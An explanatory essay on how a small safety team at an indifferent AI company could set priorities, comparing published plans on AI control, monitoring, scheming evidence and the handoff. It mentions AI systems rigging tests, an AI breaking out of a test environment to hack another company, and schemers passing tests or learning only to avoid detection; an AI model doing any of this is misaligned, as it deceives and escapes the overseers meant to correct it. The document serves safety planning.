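# How a safety team of ten to thirty people should set priorities with months left before dangerous AI

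## What is the team's situation, and how much can it get done?

Modern AI systems learn first from enormous quantities of text and then from trial and reward. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they don't write a system's aims directly, so it can end up pursuing aims they did not intend. This is called misalignment. A mild case is a coding assistant that rigs a test instead of fixing the program. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, covers a much worse case from July 2026, in which AI from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

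Scheming is narrower, and means that an AI deliberately hides its misalignment to keep or gain power. Breaking out of a test doesn't by itself count as scheming. Safety researchers worry about scheming in particular because developers usually find faults by testing a system and then retrain it to fix them, but a scheming system passes the tests by behaving well during them.

The stakes rise as a company nears the handoff, the point at which people let AI systems manage further AI development and its safety. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who wrote a roadmap for this stage, expect most companies to slide into the handoff rather than choose it deliberately, as the AI systems work faster and faster and the human staff lose track of what they are doing. If the systems in charge by then are misaligned, people may not get another chance to correct them.

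Suppose a company is a few months from building AI that could do catastrophic damage, and ten to thirty of its employees want to make that damage less likely. The company is indifferent, meaning that it talks about risk but will give up almost nothing to reduce misalignment. The team doesn't run the company, and it depends on others for most of what it needs, including computing power, information and the patience of colleagues. Much of the published planning instead assumes a developer that wants to prevent such damage and will make sacrifices to do so.

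### Four regimes and four plans

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on ways to use AI systems safely even when they may be misaligned. He separates four regimes by how much care the developer takes. In the most careful, the "safety case" regime, the developer meets a standard that would keep overall risk minimal if everyone followed it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) quantifies "safe enough" as a chance below 1% that the developer's AIs escape in their first year of use, and below 5% even if the model tries pretty hard to defeat the safeguards. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to this standard.

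In his rushed reasonable developer regime, the company means well but is too rushed to implement safety measures carefully or err on the side of caution. The rushed unreasonable developer is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them, so it is the indifferent developer described above. The existential war regime differs from the others because the developer is fighting an enemy, perhaps a hostile nation or other AIs, and would find defeat as bad as an AI takeover. It should therefore accept much more risk from its own systems.

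Greenblatt, who also works at Redwood and developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, followed in October 2025 with a set of plans labeled by letter. The plans differ in political will, which is the willingness of company leaders or governments to make sacrifices for safety, and in lead time, which is the number of months a developer could spend on safety before a rival overtakes it.

- Plan A rests on an international agreement: in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt co-wrote, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.
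- Plan B lacks such an agreement, but the United States government puts its weight behind buying its own companies more lead time.
- Plan C has only a responsible company in front, with a lead of perhaps one to twelve months and the willingness to spend much of it on safety.
- Plan D has a company that will not slow down and a handful of employees who wish it would.

The two schemes overlap but don't match exactly. Plan D corresponds to the rushed, unreasonable developer, Plan C falls within the rushed, reasonable regime, and no lettered plan covers the war. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote *AI 2040*'s technical roadmap for Plan C. Even with a company that cares and has some months to spare, the roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome. So nobody in this literature thinks a Plan D team can make things safe, but the hope is that it can make them noticeably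 less dangerous.

Shlegeris thinks planners neglect this case. If dangerous AI arrives soon, he finds it pretty likely that at least some competitive companies will have no more political will than this. Employees tend not to discuss it because honestly describing how little delay their company would tolerate would make the company look reckless. People outside the companies talk about demanding measures instead, because they worry that openly discussing undemanding ones will lower the standard everyone expects.

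### Ten people and very little political capital

In a scenario Shlegeris published on 27 January 2025, ten people inside an AI company are really concerned about catastrophe from misalignment. The company occasionally pays lip service to the dangers of very capable AI, but it doesn't take misalignment very seriously, and scheming perhaps least of all. Like many start-ups, it is a "do-ocracy", where whoever does a piece of work more or less decides how it's done, so the ten have a reasonable amount of freedom to put safety measures in place. They still have to be careful, because they can't order anyone to do anything. All they can really do is make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

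Anything they build has to be cheap, because they have no big budget for computing power. It also has to have low compliance overhead, meaning that it makes little extra work for staff outside the safety team. If a measure makes someone else's job harder, Shlegeris expects the company to roll it back. So anything that affects other people's work has to be very simple, though the ten can build things as complicated as they like for use inside their own team. Thinking about this made him keener on research into control, which means measures that limit the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned. Many control techniques, though not all, let a single team handle most of the complexity.

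The things worth doing are basically the same as they would be for a responsible developer. The ten can gather concrete evidence of risk, in the hope of raising political will. They can implement measures that make the AI less likely to escape or cause some other big problem. Or they can do alignment research, aiming for a model that people would be as comfortable as possible deferring to. Shlegeris says he has thought mostly about the safety measures, since that is his own field.

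He believes ten such people could substantially reduce the risk from their company if they were really thoughtful about it, but *Ten people on the inside* doesn't estimate by how much. The team can also draw on outside help, because during the risky period many more concerned people will work at rival developers or independent organisations than inside the company. They can produce exportable research, which is safety work done in one organisation in a form another can adopt. How much the ten should rely on these outsiders depends partly on whether their company leads the field or is one careless developer among several.

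The obvious worry about the scenario is that it gives the ten people too much. Commenters argued about what an indifferent company would let them have, but hardly anyone disputed that a company might be this indifferent.

### How much computing power would they get?

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten people having 3% of the company's compute, the computing power it has for training and running AI. Greenblatt, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic argued about that figure in the comments on *Ten people on the inside*.

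Greenblatt starts with the naive guess that a team of ten would get 1% of the compute, since a leading company might have about 1,000 researchers. But he persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate to 3%. He thinks the team can get somewhat more than its share because some of what it would ask for is obviously sensible and has several justifications. His examples are monitoring the company's internal AI use, fine-tuning a model (training it further for a narrow purpose) to give forecasts and advice, and using models to do safety research.

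Shah starts from the same 1% but lowers it for two reasons. Safety teams don't tend to use much compute, and their work must be less useful to the company than what other researchers do, or those researchers would already be doing it. He ends at perhaps 0.3%. He thinks an unusually well-selected team of ten might get 1%, but is unlikely to get 3%.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks 3% is enormous. He suggests taking 3% of your preferred estimate of a lab's compute spending and asking whether a rushed and unreasonable company would spend that much on a topic it doesn't care about, at the expense of the ones it does. He adds that 3% is probably more than OpenAI's well-known promise of "20%" to its Superalignment team, a promise OpenAI later broke.

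OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI more intelligent than all humans combined. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes the announcement, which committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the commitment would not grow with the company. Nobody told the team how to interpret "over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

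Hatfield-Dodds is right, or right enough, that 3% of a company's current compute would be more than OpenAI promised. If the promise meant 5% a year of the compute OpenAI had secured in 2023, the 3% is larger once the company has 1.7 times that compute. If it meant 20% a year, the company needs 6.7 times as much. A developer on the verge of dangerous AI has very likely passed the first threshold and quite possibly the second.

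OpenAI didn't keep the promise either. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team's requests down. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

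The only figure for a team's actual share of compute is second-hand. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, puts the share of OpenAI's Superalignment team at 1–2%. The team had about 25 people left when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. If the percentage is right and refers to the whole company's compute, each person had 0.04–0.08%, and ten people at that rate would have 0.4–0.8%. That is between Shah's guess and Greenblatt's starting point, and well below 3%.

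Superalignment had advantages that Shlegeris's ten lack. The company had publicly promised it compute, and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, was a cofounder and the chief scientist. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its allocation. Five of them said the compute problems got worse after he fell out with Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, while a sixth said the problems had plagued the team from the start. A team of ten at an indifferent developer should probably plan on less than 1% of the compute.

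Shah thinks the difference between 3% and 0.3% of the company's compute doesn't matter very much, because he believes a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. That seems right for studying a model in small experiments, but it's less clear for work that needs more compute as the company's own AI use grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that internal AI use takes a fifth of the company's compute and that reviewing the AI's output takes 2% as much compute as producing it. Reviewing everything would then take 0.4% of the company's compute. A team with 3% could do this and keep most of its compute for other projects, while a team with 0.3% could review only three quarters of the output and would have nothing left for any other project.

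### Can a safety measure leave everyone else's work alone?

Shah's main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's workflow harder. He suspects that Shlegeris vastly underestimates how complex these companies and their systems are, and how many constraints both operate under. If Shah is right, this is a much bigger problem for the ten people than a small compute budget, because their freedom to act depends on not annoying people.

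Hatfield-Dodds agrees with him, and explains that people in a rushed company get a system barely working, count that as working, and move on. Anyone who wants to change such a system needs to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. A safety team usually offers a benefit the company doesn't value, so the company refuses the change by default.

Defenders of the scenario replied that the ten people would mostly deal with internal deployments, where the company's own staff use the AI, and that these come with fewer legal and technical constraints than a product with millions of customers. They also argued that Shah was relying too heavily on his experience at Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies. Shah had said he might change his mind if the company were enough of a do-ocracy, for instance one willing to ignore laws.

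In an edit to his comment on *Ten people on the inside*, he also made a concession that matters more in practice than the general dispute. He could imagine the ten doing asynchronous monitoring of internal deployments, which means reviewing the AI systems' actions afterward, so that nobody has to wait for approval. This would still make some workflows harder, "but probably not a ton", so he thinks the obstacle looks surmountable, especially if the team combines the review with analyses the company finds useful. Another commenter had a similar thought about measures that improve the main product, such as catching jailbreaks (tricks by which users get a model to ignore its rules). With asynchronous monitoring, the team learns about a harmful action only after it has happened, which is too late to be useful for some kinds of harm.

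Part of the disagreement is about how low a measure's overhead has to be. Shah later explained that he counts the team having to bug other people for information as overhead. By that standard, he's surely right that almost every measure has some. But the ten only need measures with too little overhead for anyone to bother getting them removed. Nobody in the thread knows how little that is, and it will differ between companies and probably between managers.

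This is why the choice of people matters so much. Shah would expect something from a very well-selected group of ten, but he sees no reason to assume the group would be well selected, and he thinks "10 randomly selected AGI safety researchers probably don’t accomplish much" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across the board). Most of this was conceded in the reply, which said that at least some of the ten would need serious hustle and a political savvy that is atypical among AI safety people, though not totally absent. Sutskever's role at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. If a team has ten strong researchers but nobody who gets on with the infrastructure managers, its planner should probably add such a person before an eleventh researcher.

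### What the team may not find out

A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* listed reasons why the ten might have massive trouble doing even things that take little effort. One is siloing, where the company stops information from flowing between its parts. The safety team then can't audit risky work itself and has to persuade someone in each team to do the auditing. Auditing would otherwise have a low compliance overhead, but siloing makes it high because the work moves to people whose time the ten had hoped not to use.

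Shah argues that poor information flow is the default in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people, even without a deliberate policy, and that a company has to work actively to get flows that are merely bad. He admitted that he might again be generalising from Google, but he'd bet that more employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would agree with him than disagree. OpenAI seems to restrict information deliberately as well. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* reports that Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer there, found information strictly compartmentalised in separate Slack workspaces with layered permissions. OpenAI launched its coding product Codex in seven weeks, so a safety team that needed three weeks to get access to something would have spent nearly half of such a project waiting.

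The gravest possibility the commenter raises is that a tiny trusted core carries on the research without the rest of the staff knowing, which it can do if AI systems automate most of the work. Leaders might want this because they fear leaks, or because they intend an extremely aggressive grab for power. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* similarly predicts that only a few teams within an internal silo, plus leadership and security, will know what the newest systems can do. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that a company could keep even a runaway acceleration of its AI research secret without any government imposing secrecy on the project.

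*Training AGI in Secret* also guesses that the company now typically announces a new capability around three to nine months after it first exists. If the team's members are outside the silo and learn about the dangerous system when the public does, their three or six months may be over before they know those months had begun. Employees hear rumours and will usually know sooner than outsiders, but a team with no member inside the silo can't review or contain what goes on there, however many people it has.

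The company could also conclude that people who worry about misalignment keep causing problems, and avoid hiring them. Gathering evidence of risk is the activity most likely to provoke this reaction. Another commenter pointed out that a very irresponsible developer might block publication of such research or try to prevent it from being done, but might also be sceptical of evidence from anywhere else.

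### Thirty to 180 person-months

A person-month is one person's work for one month. A team of ten has 30 person-months in three months and 60 in six, and a team of thirty has 90 and 180. A company with 1,000 researchers has 3,000 person-months in three months, so the work of a ten-person team equals 1% of that.

Ten people with three months have only 30 person-months. If a typical project takes two people three months, they can attempt five projects, with no time to retry any that fail. Thirty people with six months can attempt thirty projects, or fifteen with a second try at each. Extra months also allow for work that extra people can't speed up, such as earning a colleague's trust or completing a training run. These totals assume that everyone works on the problem full time from the first day. A team that spends a third of its effort on asking for access, explaining itself and keeping its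 allies happy has 20 to 120 person-months left, depending on its size and deadline.

AI systems can do some of the work, and by the time danger is months away they will do a lot of it. The *AI 2040* roadmap covers a period in which AI speeds up the labour of AI research and development threefold at the start and fifteenfold by the end. It has safety research going about three times as fast on average over that period, which is one person's rough estimate for a responsible company. If that is right, 30 to 180 person-months become the equivalent of 90 to 540. But the colleagues building more capable systems speed up at least as much, and by the end of the period several times more, so the team falls behind even as it gets more done. AI labour also needs compute, so a team with 0.3% of the compute can run at most 0.3% of the company's AI workers, and the dispute about budgets becomes a dispute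 about staff. Shah said in February 2025 that 0.3% is enough, but that may not hold once AI does much of the work.

Two OpenAI teams give some indication of whether ten to thirty people is realistic, one within that range and one below it. Superalignment had about 25 people in May 2024, at a company whose departing safety lead complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The later Mission Alignment team was smaller. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) gives it seven people when OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, sixteen months after creating it, but *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, on the same site, gives six, so the exact figure is uncertain. That team's job was to translate safety principles into daily practice, which overlaps only partly with reducing misalignment. Neither team's size measures how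 many employees care about safety. When OpenAI broke up Superalignment, it reassigned the remaining members to other work, where they presumably still cared about safety but had no budget for it.

Both teams lasted less than a year and a half, and people leave before a team dissolves. The second Intelligibberish article cites a Fortune report that more than half of OpenAI's staff focused on AGI safety had left within a few months. If half of a thirty-person team leaves three months into a six-month period, the team has 135 person-months instead of 180, and those who leave may well include the people with political savvy.

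The commenters discussed at some length whether they should stay. Hatfield-Dodds had the impression that only one or two people had quit a leading lab to protest poor safety policies, and that none of those had seen staying as a viable option. Another commenter counted around six who had criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Shlegeris, who has talked to a lot of these people, says most of them found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. He usually advises people against leaving if the company has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, because many people there would try to implement reasonable safety techniques anyway. If one member of a ten-person team resigns on the first day, the team loses three to six person-months, a tenth of its total working time.

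## How do the authors of safety plans rank the team's options?

A team with 30 to 180 person-months can attempt perhaps five to thirty projects, so it has to skip most good ideas. Several researchers have published priorities that could help it choose, but only Shlegeris and Greenblatt had a team like this one in mind. The others wrote for companies that would cooperate, at least partly, so a reader has to infer what they would advise ten people who can't give orders.

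### Advice for exactly this team

Shlegeris doesn't rank his three options of evidence, protective measures and alignment research. He concentrates on protective measures because they are his field, but *Ten people on the inside* also contains better reasons to start with them. He wants researchers to work now on safety techniques that a team can implement on a low budget, and he says this is an important part of why Redwood studies control. Many control techniques also have the low compliance overhead that the ten need. These reasons suggest that he would have the ten start with protective measures, but he doesn't indicate what should come second.

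One commenter suggested that at an even worse company, where both protective measures and alignment research prove too ambitious, the ten people could put some effort into fail-safes. These wouldn't make things go well but might prevent the outcomes that look exceptionally bad. The commenter wasn't sure this was realistic and gave no example.

Greenblatt (2025) has a different emphasis in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. His Plan D team has a little compute for reducing risk and concentrates on extracting research and preparing a handoff that is plausibly safe. Extracting research presumably means getting the company's AI systems to do useful safety work, since he gives that a lot of weight elsewhere. He adds a Plan E for a company where hardly anyone works on the problem, and there he would focus on raising political will. He estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under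 Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E. He concludes that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, and that a lot depends on the companies' staff and leaders.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt developed many of these ideas together, so the difference is a bit surprising. It may only reflect what each was thinking about at the time. The team still has to choose, because someone who spends a month watching the current AI can't spend that month on the AI that will take over the work.

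In May 2026 Greenblatt listed his top candidates for big pushes in technical safety across the whole field. One is to make AI systems generally better at conceptual work, meaning reasoning about questions whose answers are hard to check. He accepts that some of his candidates would have safety-minded people doing work that brings powerful AI closer and might have no value. So he'd want to know whether other researchers would do the work later anyway and how much it would speed up AI in general. An indifferent company would probably fund this candidate gladly, so the ten could easily work on it, but it may be a somewhat doubtful use of their time. This is an inference, since Greenblatt didn't discuss the candidate for Plan D.

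### What Greenblatt and Larsen would do with a willing leader

The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap is the most detailed of these plans, though Greenblatt and Larsen call it a very rough draft. One of the scenario's authors pointed out in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement that the roadmap's Plan C company has much less lead time than the scenario allows.

The plan has four phases. The company prepares until AI triples the labour that goes into AI research. It then keeps its AI systems under control while getting as much safety work out of them as it can. When the systems can automate both AI research and the accompanying safety work, the company stops increasing their general capabilities and uses most of its lead to make a handoff safe. After the handoff, the AI systems manage the situation and the people no longer need an overall strategy.

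The pause is deliberately late because more capable systems do more safety work per month, so a month of lead is worth more near the end than at the start. This assumes that the company can control its systems until then. Nobody knows very precisely when that point will come. Larsen's 80% range for how much AI would be speeding up AI research by then is 5 to 100 times.

Greenblatt and Larsen divide the research effort of the first two phases among six areas:

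- Control covers both the research and putting its results into practice.
- Misalignment analogies are AI systems that resemble a schemer in some way, which researchers build so that they have something to study.
- Elicitation and handoff viability means getting better safety work out of AI systems, and making them fit to take over.
- Miscellaneous science includes interpretability (reading a model's inner workings) and research on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer or action.
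- Buying time means using AI labour to persuade governments and rivals to allow more months for safety, or to make those months cheaper for them.
- Evaluating and demonstrating capabilities helps people outside the company understand what is happening.

They also split the value within misalignment analogies, with low confidence. Half comes from systems that become schemers without direct training to scheme, even if researchers rigged the conditions. A third comes from looser analogies, such as a model that expresses conservative views only when it's confident it's talking to a conservative. The remaining sixth comes from systems that researchers train to act like schemers.

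A Plan D team can't just scale this division down. For the second phase, Greenblatt and Larsen assume that control is basically working, after dedicated effort and some help from AI labour, and that the United States government could be persuaded to slow other developers. An indifferent company won't have made that effort. If the ten find that nobody has done the basic control work, they should presumably spend a bigger share of their time on it than the roadmap's company would, though this is an inference from the assumptions, not a recommendation Greenblatt and Larsen make.

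They mention Plan D when they discuss the pause. Under Plan D, the company may keep training more capable systems, and the safety team can't stop it. The team might then have to wait for a more capable system before it can finish even basic research on whether a handoff could work. At a willing company, management would decide whether to go past the planned stopping point, but under Plan D it happens anyway, and the team has to make what use it can of the better AI.

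Two other changes apply to desperate situations in general, and it's an inference that the ten would be in one. If a company catches an AI doing something clearly malign, Greenblatt and Larsen are wary of training that behaviour away, because the AI may only learn not to get caught. They think it can still be worth doing when the company is going to use a probable schemer anyway and has little other protection. They also consider giving up control early and hoping the AI systems aren't scheming, to save resources for the handoff. They call this a "non-insane bet". It works only if scheming is reasonably unlikely before the handoff, and they believe most of the difficulty in handing off safely is avoiding scheming.

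Ten people can't do most of the work of buying time, which needs a lot of AI labour and good relations with governments, but they can demonstrate risk. The roadmap also includes a way to prepare for this. If a company catches an AI scheming, outsiders may suspect it of staging the incident, so Greenblatt and Larsen want records that a sceptical third party can reasonably verify. Ten people could start keeping these records without asking for many resources.

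### Hobbhahn's two layers

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, imagines a company that fully believes it will build AGI by 2027. The company will carry out his plan but won't accept a delay of more than three months. It is in more of a hurry than the roadmap's leader and much more cooperative than an indifferent developer.

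He thinks the company must do at least two things. It must secure its model weights, the files that contain a trained AI, because safety work on a model means little if someone can steal it or the model can copy itself out. He asks for at least level 4 on a five-level security scale, which Greenblatt describes as enough to withstand a state's routine attacks but not its highest-priority ones. The company must also make sure that the first AI to speed up safety research a lot, say tenfold, isn't successfully scheming. If it isn't, the company can use that AI to work on the problems of the next one.

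Hobbhahn conservatively assumes no scientific breakthrough in safety and no major change in governance, so his plan relies on improved versions of the tools that existed in January 2025. He sorts the work into two layers. He believes that a plan without the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe, and that the second layer reduces risk substantially but has lower priority. He doesn't rank the items within a layer.

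The first layer starts with the chain of thought: Hobbhahn wants companies to keep building AI systems whose written reasoning is readable and reflects the real reasons for their actions. If companies manage that, the main defence is detailed monitoring of reasoning and actions, with control as a backup. If they don't, the main defence is control that doesn't depend on readable reasoning. The layer also includes a much better understanding of scheming, good evaluations and high security. Hobbhahn includes evaluations because a company can't otherwise tell whether its monitoring and control work, and he guesses that building evaluations takes at least as much work as developing the methods. A team that budgets six person-months for a monitoring system should perhaps budget another six for testing how well it works.

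His second layer contains better alignment training for near-term models, continued research on interpretability and on supervising AI systems that are hard to check, openness about the company's safety plans, and a safety-first culture. The research is in this layer because he thinks working out the fundamentals first is too risky when time is short. The culture is there because he doesn't think companies can develop it in time. He suspects that only militaries have the kind he means, if anyone does. If he could have only part of that culture, he'd want leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and to look for that evidence.

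A safety team at an indifferent company couldn't do much of what Hobbhahn lists. Readable reasoning depends on how the company designs and trains its models, and he would accept up to twice the cost for ordinary uses and five times for high-stakes ones to keep it. He notes that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not accept that cost either. High security requires rules for everyone, which ten people can't impose. The team could still work on monitoring, control, evaluations and the study of scheming. His proposal to go through 100 million real model responses and see how often something like scheming turns up looks especially suitable. He calls it low-effort and high-insight, but it needs access to a large amount of real usage data, so the siloing that might keep the team out of risky projects could also prevent this work.

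### What survives from the older plans

*The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) sets out what Anthropic or a similar developer would need to do. Sam Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic but was giving his own view. Until AI can replace people in remote work, he says, staying close to the frontier is "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints that may be very demanding, because the company's safety work depends on having frontier models to study. This is the only item that a developer indifferent to safety will take care of without help.

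Next, Bowman wants the company to largely solve alignment training for early systems of this kind, well enough to use them for research and sell them widely. He also wants safeguards outside the model that prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. He suggests that in this early period the safeguards may be as important for safety as conventional alignment work, largely because progress on them is easier to measure. Bowman was addressing a much larger organisation, but that reason holds at any company. A team with a few months needs to find out quickly whether something works, so his argument supports starting with safeguards.

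Several other items depend on management, because ten people can draft a policy or a safety case but can't make anyone follow it. Bowman wants safety cases, security that stops all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, and a well-calibrated version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to how dangerous its models might be.

He does offer them one useful idea, the "LeCun Test", named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Suppose another developer adopts the policy as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still make that developer behave safely, or at least make any failure to do so visible to everyone. The indifferent developer is much like this one, except that it hasn't agreed to be bound. If the company did adopt such a policy earlier, the team can point to it. If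 not, the team can still use the test to judge its own measures, which may have to keep working under a manager who sees no point in them.

A later plan, which Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025, is more pessimistic. It assumes that researchers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time, and that they are even less likely to know whether they have succeeded. Under the plan, the company therefore audits a model for signs of misalignment, rewinds the training if it finds any, and tries again. A team of ten might manage the audit, but it can't make the company discard weeks of training over the results, so for the team the audit is mainly a source of evidence.

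In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) prefers a set of plays, each of which helps a little if it goes a little well, even if people badly neglect the others, to a plan that has to succeed at every step. He names four plays: alignment research, standards and monitoring for AI companies, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. He doesn't rank them, and he considers personal fit a reasonable way for most people to choose among them.

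A team of ten can't take the careful-company option. Karnofsky calls helping AI companies the trickiest item on his list, with the biggest downside, because he knows of no failsafe way to decide how far to trust a company's leaders. (He discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president.) The team can still do part of the other three: alignment research, standards and security. Alignment research needs nobody's approval if it's small enough, and he thinks one convincing demonstration of an AI that behaves well only to avoid detection could make a big difference to the case for standards. He also believes a small handful of highly effective people could do a lot for security, but they would have to work in the security department. For a safety team, this might mean getting on very good terms with that department rather than starting a security project.

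Even under his weak, voluntary standards, he imagines that the risk of someone blowing the whistle on inaccurate results would be one check on a company's tests of its own models. The ten employees can create that risk without taking any action, as long as management knows they would notice inaccuracies.

### Would they do more good outside?

All of these plans assume that somebody stays at the company and does the work. Others think the team would contribute most by putting pressure on the company from outside, warning the public or resigning.

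The argument for this starts with the shortage of time. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, report his view that people can probably solve alignment, but not in three months and probably not in time. If he's right, the ten most need more months, which they can't gain by working inside the company. Governments could provide that time if enough credible people told them what was going on.

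Company researchers have that credibility. Advocates of speaking out distinguish between a company that talks about risk and one that says it would rather everyone stopped, itself included. Politicians often hear companies talk about risk, but one advocate reports that several elected officials have found it suspicious that companies don't say they would rather everyone stopped. He thinks even twelve respected people inside one company could shift what their colleagues feel able to say, and the team has about that many. He also thinks staying quietly does harm, because companies point to their alignment research as a reason to let the dangerous work go on, and each researcher who stays without objecting helps them make that argument. If the researchers all resigned together, policymakers would be much more likely to ask what was wrong.

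The first comment on Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* makes a similar point. It says his plan assumes governments won't react in time, and so leaves out work that might make them react. A government-focused plan would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, practised explanations for senior policymakers, and proposals ready for when a government suddenly takes an interest. The commenter doesn't predict that this will happen, but thinks everyone should be very uncertain about it, because the American government has changed its mind quickly before. ChatGPT drew it into AI in a way that many people hadn't expected.

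A safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued against speaking out. He doubted that more than 50 of the thousands of AI company employees would do so, and he didn't see why their statements would matter when scientists as famous as Geoffrey Hinton already say the same thing. He worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them about more important decisions. He also doubted that a mass resignation would leave companies without alignment research to show, because much of the ordinary work of getting models to do what users want can pass for alignment research with a policymaker, and the people doing that work wouldn't resign.

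A former OpenAI employee once agreed with him but no longer does. Looking back, the employee had been afraid to speak publicly even when he saw nothing concrete worth fearing. He now believes that quiet influence does very little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo on honest talk. The two main opponents agreed on a point useful to the ten. For researchers without a public profile, both preferred open argument inside the company, such as a memo that people actually pass around, to public statements.

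In the comments under *Ten people on the inside*, someone asked whether the post implied that fewer safety people should quit in protest. Shlegeris usually advises people to stay if the company has very few safety staff. He answered that "in protest" was mostly the wrong description, since most of the people he'd talked to hadn't directly criticised their companies after leaving. The commenter who had counted about six critical departures from OpenAI objected that almost everyone who left in the previous year had done so with a pretty big public message.

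Richard Ngo, one of the people on that list, then corrected the description of his case. He said he had left OpenAI in significant part because he found its leadership untrustworthy, which he considered different from its having bad safety policies. He found it really hard to know what the right policies were at the time. He thought many of the policies that safety people, himself included, had pushed for were mostly for show, valuable as costly signals rather than for what they did. The exception was better security, which he really wished OpenAI would put in place.

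Another commenter argued that the departures were evidence about the scenario itself, because the people who left knew more than outsiders about what a safety team could achieve and had decided it wasn't enough. This is a fair point, but weaker than it seems. The same commenter noted that quitting over safety sounds better than quitting over performance, so the stated reasons may not be the true ones. Another reply argued that someone willing to tolerate an unpleasant workplace and focus on implementation could have stayed. If people left because their research would go better elsewhere, their leaving is little evidence about whether a team that gave up on research could get monitoring to work.

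The sharpest question in the thread was whether easy measures that upset nobody do more good than the same people could do at another company. The answer depends on the person. A researcher with good ideas and no patience for managers probably should leave. Someone who already has access to the company's systems gives up much more by leaving, because nobody outside can replace that access within a few months.

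Timing also complicates the choice. The ten can stay now and resign later, but they can't resign and then come back, which favours waiting. However, a warning in the last month gives a government no time to act, so if the team intends to warn anyone, it needs to decide early what evidence would prompt the warning. One commenter suggested that whistleblowing and anonymous leaks would go well with concrete evidence of risk. The ten would need evidence for almost any form of pressure, and they can best collect it from inside.

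### Tasks and authors compared

In the table, "stated" means the author wrote it, for whatever company he had in mind, and "inferred" means it follows from something else he wrote. "Silent" means the plan doesn't take a position on the task. Bowman's column covers his chapter on preparation.

| Task | Shlegeris | Greenblatt and Larsen | Hobbhahn | Bowman | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and show evidence of risk | Stated: one of three options | Stated: an area of its own | Stated: layer 1 | Stated: wants unequivocal test results | Stated: one demonstration could matter a lot |
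| Monitor and control the AI | Stated as an option; first place inferred | Stated: an area of its own | Stated: layer 1 | Stated: maybe as important as alignment | Stated: only as a long shot |
| Do alignment research or prepare the handoff | Stated: one of three options | Stated: an area of its own, and Greenblatt's focus under Plan D | Stated: layer 2 | Stated: a main goal | Stated: one of four plays |
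| Secure the model weights | Silent | Stated: first within security | Stated: layer 1 | Stated: a main goal | Stated: one of four plays |
| Keep the chain of thought readable | Silent | Stated: best fallback if testing fails | Stated: layer 1 | Silent | Silent |
| Get governments to allow more time | Inferred: evidence should raise political will | Stated: an area of its own | Inferred: low, as he expects no major change | Inferred: company policy as an example to others | Stated: through standards and regulation |
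| Resign or warn the public | Stated: usually advises staying where safety staff are few | Silent on resigning; stated: tell the public about a caught schemer | Silent | Silent | Inferred: whistleblowing keeps tests honest |

All the authors include evidence of risk in their plans. They disagree about whether to work on the AI the company has now or on making a later one trustworthy. Hobbhahn explicitly puts protection first, and Shlegeris probably would too, while Greenblatt has the Plan D team concentrate on research and the handoff. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, a LessWrong post, goes further and argues for a general shift of attention toward techniques that suit alignment. Its author grants that control is more straightforward to work with. That advantage matters a lot to a team with one attempt at each project, though a field with years to work can treat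 it as minor.

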